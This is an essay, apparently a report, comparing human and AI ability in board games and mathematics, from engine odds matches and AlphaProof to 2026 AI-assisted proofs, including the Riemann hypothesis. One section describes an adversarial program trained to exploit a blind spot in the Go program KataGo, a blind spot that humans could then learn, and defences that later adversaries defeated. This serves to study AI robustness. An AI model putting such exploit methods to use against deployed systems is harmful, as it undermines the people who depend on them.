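People may still help in ways that these results can't show. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong discussion, a former highly ranked player reports using several engines at once and knowing their strengths and weaknesses. The player also says that correspondence players look for errors in opening books and try to steer opponents into them. But if both sides have similar engines and skill, they will mostly draw whether or not the people matter. A better experiment would match an expert against a beginner, with the same engines and equal computing power. Starting from positions where one side is close to losing would produce fewer draws and make any human contribution easier to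 see.

This would be a direct redundancy test for chess. The available results suggest that engines would pass it or come very close, at least from the normal starting position.

People can still see things that a leading chess engine misses in some unusual positions. One example is a fortress, in which a player with fewer pieces sets up a barrier that the opponent can't get through. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish evaluated its position as almost certainly winning. Its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas, gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew. People can easily see that Stockfish had no way through. But Leela built the fortress without human help, so a program that consulted both engines could also have avoided Stockfish's mistake.

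People still improve engines between games. Volunteers train Leela's networks and adjust its settings, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman chooses its openings for games in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. An engine can therefore need no human help in choosing moves but still depend on people to improve it.

### Giving grandmasters a knight, a rook or a queen

Winning nearly every game shows that an engine is stronger, but not by how much. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts Leela's rating above 3,600 and Carlsen's at 2,833. If those numbers were on the same scale, Leela would score about 99% against him. But engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the gap is only a rough measure of Leela's advantage.

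Odds matches give a more direct measure. The engine starts without one of its pieces, and the organisers can adjust the handicap until the two sides are evenly matched. The table shows recent results for versions of Leela. Blitz games allow each player only a few minutes.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
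| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | A knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, later match | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 22–9 |
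| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | A queen, in return for one of Xiong's knights | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost at knight odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose the match at rook odds as well. Leela Chess Zero offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Xiong's win is more impressive than it looks, because several other grandmasters tried and none came close.

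The first two matches show how much strategy matters. Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Leela lost heavily to one and beat the other nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a network trained specially for odds games. An engine without a knight should lose to a perfect opponent whatever it plays. It therefore needs to choose positions in which a human is likely to make mistakes, which isn't the same as choosing the best moves against another engine.

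Thinking time matters at least as much. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares Leela's results at rook odds in slow games and in blitz against players in the world's top 50. Leela performed like a player rated 2,321 in the slow games and 2,909 in blitz. Over 60 moves, players would have had two hours each in the slow games and five minutes each in blitz. Having 24 times as long to think therefore helped people by almost 600 rating points, compared with about 500 usually in ordinary chess. Even in the slow games, everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

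From these games, Kaufman estimates that in a slow game, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 if it started without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 if it started without a knight. Leela could have had more time and computing power. In Jerusalem it played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on a home computer.

Chess engines outperform humans by a large but limited margin. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* contrasts chess with arithmetic, where a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. No engine can do a lifetime of human chess thinking in a second. The essay suggests that human brains are fairly good at recognizing patterns in chess but poor at following thousands of separate lines of play, so engines win mainly because they can follow those lines.

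In the odds matches, none of Leela's opponents had the time or shared analysis that a collective baseline would allow. A group of grandmasters with several days for each move and a shared tree of analysis, but no modern engine, would probably need a smaller handicap than one grandmaster with an hour. With equal pieces, the group might draw some games. Nobody has tried this, although the format of the 1999 game would suit it. If the group could use a modern engine, it would probably draw most of its games, but the engine would be doing nearly all the analysis.

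### Amateurs against superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs and plays far better than human professionals. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed while the adversary practised against it.

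The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Letting KataGo search further before each move made the attack less effective, but didn't stop it.

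People could learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that its inventors hadn't trained against.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of ring-shaped groups to its training. The researchers then tested that version and two other defences by training a new adversary against each.

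| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that contain ring-shaped groups | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Each defence helped against older attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks used variations of the same ring.

These results also contradict an assumption behind Elo ratings, that a single number for each player can describe who tends to beat whom. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. A system could therefore have a rating far above everyone else's and still lose regularly to an opponent who had studied its weaknesses.

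This is one of the better results for humanity, because a group with good tools beat a system that no individual could beat by normal play. But the researchers had unusual advantages. They could play as often as they liked against a fixed copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses. An AI system would be harder to exploit if it kept its network secret, limited how often people could test it, or updated itself after each defeat. The researchers also relied on another AI program to discover the attack.

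### Poker and Stratego

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker and Stratego players have to act without knowing what the opponent holds, and they can bluff. A program for these games therefore needs a strategy that works even if the opponent knows its tendencies, which usually means choosing some moves at random. For example, if a poker player bet only with good cards, opponents would soon learn to fold.

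Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four professionals in January 2017 and won by a wide margin. It was partly playing against a group, because the professionals played separately but met in the evenings to compare notes and look for weaknesses. Overnight, Libratus computed better responses to the bets they had used most successfully against it. The players' discoveries therefore quickly became less useful, whereas the attack on KataGo kept working.

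Two years later its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Poker matches need to be this long because luck decides most individual hands. Preparing Pluribus's basic strategy cost only about $150 in cloud computing, so its success came from a good method rather than enormous computing power.

Programs took longer to surpass humans at Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. There are too many possible arrangements to track each one separately. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on a gaming site and reached the site's top three, which was still within the human range. In 2025 Ataraxos, a program trained for a few thousand dollars, went well beyond that range. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history,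 winning 15, drawing four and losing one.

Hidden information therefore doesn't prevent AI systems from overtaking people, at least when the rules and possible actions are known. In business or war, a player can also change the rules, bring in new participants or take actions nobody had listed.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess players already copy openings from engines. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) explains that engines found good defences for Black in positions that players once considered dubious. In the first nine games of the 2026 world championship match, White put Black under real pressure from the opening in only three.

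People can memorise moves without understanding why they work. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn something more general from AlphaZero. They looked for concepts in its network, representing each as a direction in the space of the network's internal values. To find a concept, they searched for a direction that separated the positions predicted along AlphaZero's chosen line of play from those predicted along a weaker alternative.

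Many of these directions were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new positions. They also removed concepts that could be described just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own games, to keep those that might be new to people.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the final set than in the first.

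The size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment had only four participants, each of whom solved a small number of puzzles. There was also no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Still, the experiment is evidence that people can understand some superhuman strategies. But it took a research team to extract the concepts and a grandmaster to learn them, and the participants improved on selected puzzles rather than reaching AlphaZero's level of play.

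### From games to open-ended problems

Few other activities allow as much practice as games. VnExpress reported that Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games of chess against itself by June 2024. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would finish 219,000, so it would take more than 11,000 such people to match Leela's total. Leela could practice this much because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and immediately determine who has won. Practice on this scale isn't possible in cancer research, where researchers can't quickly run a billion trials, or in economic policy, where a government can't return to the same starting conditions and try again.

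Games also understate what large groups can do, because ten thousand people can't usefully divide up one chess move but can run ten thousand different experiments. A machine's victory over the best chess player may be close to a victory over all chess players, since crowds have done no better than a draw against the best individual. In research, a whole field can usually do far more than its best individual.

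People also choose what a game-playing system works on. AlphaZero did not have to decide whether chess was worth studying, invent a new game or recognize a badly posed question, so its results are evidence of ability in search and strategy but little evidence of meta-level ability. Mathematics lies somewhere between games and most research. Lean can check a proof as reliably as a computer can detect checkmate, but nobody supplies a list of theorems to aim for, and a search for a proof has no fixed number of moves.

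## How machines search for proofs

A chess player chooses from about 30 legal moves, but the number of possible next steps in a proof is unlimited, because a step can introduce any expression. A program therefore can't try every option even one step ahead, and needs a good strategy for picking a few promising ones.

### A proof that the primes never run out

About 2,300 years ago, Euclid proved that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. A proof of this in Lean starts with the statement as its goal, and each step, called a tactic, changes what remains to be proved. A short proof goes as follows.

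1. Let p be the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n.
2. Split the goal in two: show that p is prime, and show that p is larger than n.
3. p is prime, because a smaller factor of p (other than 1) would also divide n! + 1, and p is the smallest number that does.
4. p is larger than n, because otherwise it would be one of the numbers multiplied together in n!. It would then divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide their difference, which is 1.

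If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5.

Almost all the difficulty lies in the first step. Factorials don't appear in the goal, but once someone suggests n! + 1, the rest is routine. The expression for p combines five symbols: "smallest factor", "plus", "factorial", n and 1. A program with 1,000 symbols to choose from would have up to 1,000⁵ (10¹⁵) combinations of that length to search, and the required length wouldn't be known in advance.

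### From a goal to a checked proof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Given the current goal and the facts established so far, a neural network suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof will need. Lean runs each tactic and either rejects it or returns the new goals. The search focuses mostly on the branches that seem closest to a proof, and it ends when no goals remain.

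When a tactic splits a goal into two, the search must prove both, whereas only one of two alternative tactics has to work. AlphaProof rates a split position by its harder goal. If the network estimates that "p is prime" needs one more step and "p is larger than n" needs four, the position counts as four steps from a proof, and the search can concentrate on the second goal.

AlphaZero always practised from the same starting position, but a theorem prover needs many different problems. To supply them, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. After training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, with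 only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search.

The trained system also solved more problems when it used more computation. The table shows the share it solved from past Olympiads and from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem, on one chip | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
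| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, including practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, including practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last row, AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing as in the first but solved only about twice as many problems. For the last two rows, it trained on variants of each problem it was trying to solve. For instance, one variant of Euclid's theorem is that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The same trick works if 4 × n! − 1 replaces n! + 1, so practice on one version helps with the other.

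At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it tried, taking two to three days for each. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems, and on past Olympiads it solved 20% of the problems in combinatorics and over 70% of those in algebra and number theory. General-purpose models have since overtaken it. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in Lean for about $8 each.

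### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

Lean checks a proof step by step, so the time this takes depends mainly on the proof's length. A computer could search for a proof by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. This search will eventually find a proof if one exists, and will run forever if none does. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell in advance whether the search will end.

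Limiting the length of proofs makes the search finite but not practical. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is an NP problem, because a computer can quickly check any proposed proof. It is also NP-hard, so a method that always found short proofs quickly would show that P equals NP.

Even some simple parts of mathematics are hard in this sense. A computer can in principle settle any statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for some statements of length n, any method needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 50 symbols could take more than 4 billion steps, and one of 100 symbols more than 10³⁰⁸.

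Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, conclude from such results that open questions will remain difficult for computers to settle for essentially the same reason they are difficult for people. They examine three successes of automation and describe all of them as refined brute force. In one, from 2016, a program showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

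They also point out that each of the three results can be proved by finding some finite object, which a program can do by testing candidates. Many famous conjectures instead make a claim about every number. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and testing even numbers one by one can never prove it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a 2025 blog post, Dean and Naibo wrote that they knew of no significant open question of this kind that automation had settled.

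This is no longer true. Dean and Naibo list the Riemann hypothesis among the claims about every number, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorems about hardness still hold, but Dean and Naibo raised the possibility that the questions mathematicians choose to study are easier than most. They also noted that a proof is finite, so a search can find one even for a claim about every number.

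Calling all these methods brute force also hides large differences between them. One of Dean and Naibo's examples is FunSearch, a 2024 program that looked for large sets of points with no three in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each side. An exhaustive search would have to consider over 10¹⁹⁷⁵ sets, while FunSearch needed about 2.5 million attempts. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that its success still lacks a satisfactory explanation.

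### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, keeps a collection of computer programs and repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite the ones that score best. A separate piece of code does the scoring. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, most of which involved finding an object that was as large, small or efficient as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

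For most problems, the evolving programs were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow request to the language model could therefore supply a strategy that ordinary computing then used to search quickly through millions of candidates.

The researchers compared an expensive language model with one priced 15 to 30 times lower. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many requests but still cost less overall, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only the expensive model wasn't always best, and the researchers suggest that weaker models sometimes add useful variety.

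In their most revealing experiment, AlphaEvolve did much better after the researchers told it that a better answer existed. The problem concerned Nikodym sets in a finite version of the plane with q × q points. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out about q × log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 94,000 points to about a million.

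People also improved on AlphaEvolve's work. In the three-dimensional version of this problem, AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated surfaces. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added ideas from probability, which produced a better set than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

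One of the four researchers was Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were already within reach, but where finding the right combination of standard ideas took too much time. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires "genuinely new, deep insights". This judgement covers one system in 2025, and AlphaEvolve was built to find examples, not to prove general theorems.

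### Longer searches and better models

Many recent theorem-proving systems follow a plan that people designed, in which some AI agents divide up the problem, others prove the parts and others rate the attempts. Moalla and colleagues tested whether such designs are necessary. In their system, h1, a single language model edits a Lean file and receives Lean's feedback after every edit. It can also look up results in mathlib, Lean's shared library of proved theorems. When a finished attempt fails, h1 summarises what worked and what didn't, and the model continues from there. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours.

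h1 attempted a sample of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved 66 with a spending limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150. Using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 66 for less than $9 each and 78 with a larger budget. Switching to a better model was therefore more cost-effective than searching longer, although these figures also depend on what each company charges.

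The researchers also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Reaching the same success rate with three shorter attempts cost $202. During a long attempt, the model can apply what it learned from an abandoned approach to the next one, whereas each separate attempt starts from nothing.

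Persistence also mattered. h1's detailed instructions include one not to give up just because a problem is open. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, at the same maximum cost per attempt.

A designed search still did better in one case. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that evolves proof outlines and runs several provers in parallel, solved the sixth Erdős problem, which h1 failed to solve in 16 attempts.

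Both systems still fail on most open problems. h1 settled eight of 236, and according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 from Erdős's collection, at a few hundred dollars each. h1 also disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. That version was false because it left out a condition. Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

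### Informal reasoning and formal search

A language model can also plan a proof in ordinary language before writing any Lean. This is quicker because the plan can leave out routine details, but mistakes are harder to notice. Moalla and colleagues varied how much a model reasons before each action. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at $20.63 each with little reasoning and 99 at $5.34 each with a lot. With more reasoning, it also checked its work in Lean far less often. For this model, thinking through a step in advance cost less than trying many steps to see which failed.

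Some systems, such as Harmonic's Aristotle, combine a tree search over Lean steps with informal reasoning (*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, 2026). In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, working from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and for which nobody found an earlier solution.

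A few months later, OpenAI solved a much better-known Erdős problem, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI's statement that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system that people had set up to search through proof strategies.

Formal proofs of research results can require splitting the work into many smaller proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean. To prove seven main theorems, it had to prove 258 statements, including lemmas, which are smaller results used along the way. A good lemma also saves work because later steps can reuse it without a new proof.

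AI systems seem to be worse than people at organising proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared OpenAI's Lean proofs with those in mathlib by calculating how much shorter each proof could become if it proved every repeated piece only once. The AI proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for mathlib. In 40% of the AI proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer overall, compared with 13% in mathlib. Mathlib's contributors write for reuse, so this isn't a comparison with typical human first drafts. But the results suggest that AI can find a valid proof without finding the most useful way to organise it.

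### What would count as a new proof strategy

A proof strategy is new if nobody has used its central idea on that kind of problem before, and if a wide search with known techniques would not have found the proof with similar effort. By this standard, replacing n! + 1 with 4 × n! − 1 is a small adaptation of Euclid's strategy. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved a much more general theorem, that infinitely many primes leave any given remainder when divided by any given number, unless the remainder and the number share a factor greater than 1. Euclid's trick doesn't extend to all these cases, so Dirichlet used methods from analysis, the field that grew out of calculus. His strategy was new, and mathematicians have since used it on many other problems.

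Using a known technique where nobody had thought to try it falls between these two examples. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) classifies most AI results as either this or counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medal winner, also stresses the difference between counterexamples and proofs. He wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object, so a solver can keep guessing until one works. On this view, a set of successes that are mostly counterexamples would be weaker evidence of new strategies than a set of general proofs.

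But some counterexamples are too hard to find by guessing. In July 2026 Claude found one to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomials. Tao, quoted in benn's *Brute intelligence*, called it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Finding it probably required good judgement about where to look. People may also overlook a counterexample because they believe the conjecture and never look for one. Gowers suggested this as a possible reason nobody had solved the unit-distance problem earlier.

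Experts can also disagree about how original a proof is. When GPT-5.5 Pro improved on a result by the mathematician Rajagopal, Rajagopal thought the proof's key idea was "completely original". Gowers called the work a "non-trivial extension" and compared it to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research*. Both views can be right, because an original idea can still depend heavily on someone else's method.

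The experiment with Nikodym sets suggests a way to measure part of this. Researchers could give a system the central idea of a proof as a hint and compare how much computing it needs with and without the hint. If the hint only halves the computing needed, a wide search would have found the proof anyway. If the system fails without the hint even with a thousand times as much computing, success depended mainly on having the idea. Researchers would still have to search the literature to see whether the idea was new, and they would have to test a system that was not trained on the proof.

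They would also need a record of who contributed what. Crouzeix's conjecture, which concerns matrices, was one of the 67 problems on which Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve. Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger solved it in August 2026. According to their disclosure, summarised in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Pro explored strategies and supplied a key lead, while they developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves.

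## The open problems solved with AI in 2026

A famous open problem is one that a whole field, with all its tools, has failed to solve, so an AI system solving one is better evidence about how AI compares with humanity than an AI system beating the best chess player. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. People contributed much more to some of these solutions than to others, and the companies published little about failed attempts.

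### From unit distances to linear programming

On 20 May, OpenAI announced its solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and a cleverly scaled grid has slightly more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement has many more pairs than such grids. For large n, the number of pairs would then stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Understanding AI describes it as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

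On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the question is whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents showed that it can if a smooth outside force pushes it, which the official statement of the problem allows.

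Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI had started only a week earlier, when it gave a powerful model a group of problems and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for a year. Buckmaster posted their results on related equations a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that they built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November the pair published a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* says they had not yet released a numerical certificate that this proof needs.

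In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One way to count the primes up to X is to give each prime p, and each of its powers, a weight of log p. The total up to a million is about 999,587, which is 413 short of a million. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the gap between the total and X never grows much faster than the square root of X. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows a larger exponent than 1/2, provided it is fixed and below 1. For example, when X is 10²⁰, its square root is 10¹⁰ and X^0.9 is 10¹⁸.

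Mathematicians usually state both claims in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) are points in a plane. Apart from one well-understood group, all the zeros lie inside a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they all lie at least some fixed distance from its edges.

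In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. For some specially structured inputs, a quantum computer can answer a question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The theorem rules out such a large advantage for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

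Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Four days later, OpenAI published solutions to two problems in linear programming, which means finding the best choice under limits that are simple sums, such as the most profitable mix of bread and cakes a bakery can make with its flour and oven time. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Fast methods for linear programming already existed, but their number of arithmetic steps could depend on how many digits the numbers had. OpenAI's new algorithm removes this dependence.

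The other problem is geometric. The permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, and one popular method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner. Any two corners of a cube are at most three edges apart. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that even in high dimensions, the shortest path between two corners never grows faster than a fixed power of the solid's size. OpenAI disproved it, so a method that only moves along edges from an arbitrary corner can't be fast in every case.

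### From 650 failed ideas to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Even 100% would not have been a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and a few could lie elsewhere without changing the percentage.

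Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to examine them. Anthropic says the human contribution was mostly messages such as "keep going". It published one copy's work in *How the one-half result was found* (2026). The coordinating copy had asked this copy to develop a particular idea for limiting the zeros off the line. This copy concluded that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object to reach a result by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. The session took about three and a half hours. Claude therefore searched widely, but could also change its strategy within a single attempt.

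Neither Anthropic nor the number theorist James Maynard expected these techniques to lead to the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Alpöge's proof used a different approach. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* gives a timeline that starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced an idea called the Stepanov determinant, and ends 41 days later with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions.

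Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar hypothesis in 1969, in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. His method limits how many points can have some property by constructing a polynomial that is zero several times at each of them. The polynomial (x − 3)⁵, for example, counts as having five zeros at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros in total, so if it has five at each of the points, there are at most 20 points. To show that a zero is repeated, Stepanov used derivatives, which measure how fast a function changes. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, which had kept his method from working on the original problem.

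Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge's substitute is a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition of a zero. Alpöge wrote that he had wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. He said Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made dozens of suggestions that left him in awe. One was to use a chain of √X lifts for the weighted count of primes up to X, so a count up to a million would need 1,000 lifts.

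This account is hard to check. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, and his announcement didn't specify the version of Claude. He also admitted he had not mastered some of the mathematics Claude used. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the main gap as higher-rank automorphic forms, the theory behind the symmetric functions in the chain. On this evidence, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude carried out steps that he could not have done as quickly himself, and perhaps not at all.

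### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), gives four reasons for trusting it:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
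- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matches mathlib's statement exactly.
- Several proof checkers accepted every step, including some with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These checkers are written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also made sure that the proof doesn't assume its own conclusion. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

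Many early reports also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later said this was a joke, but he admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

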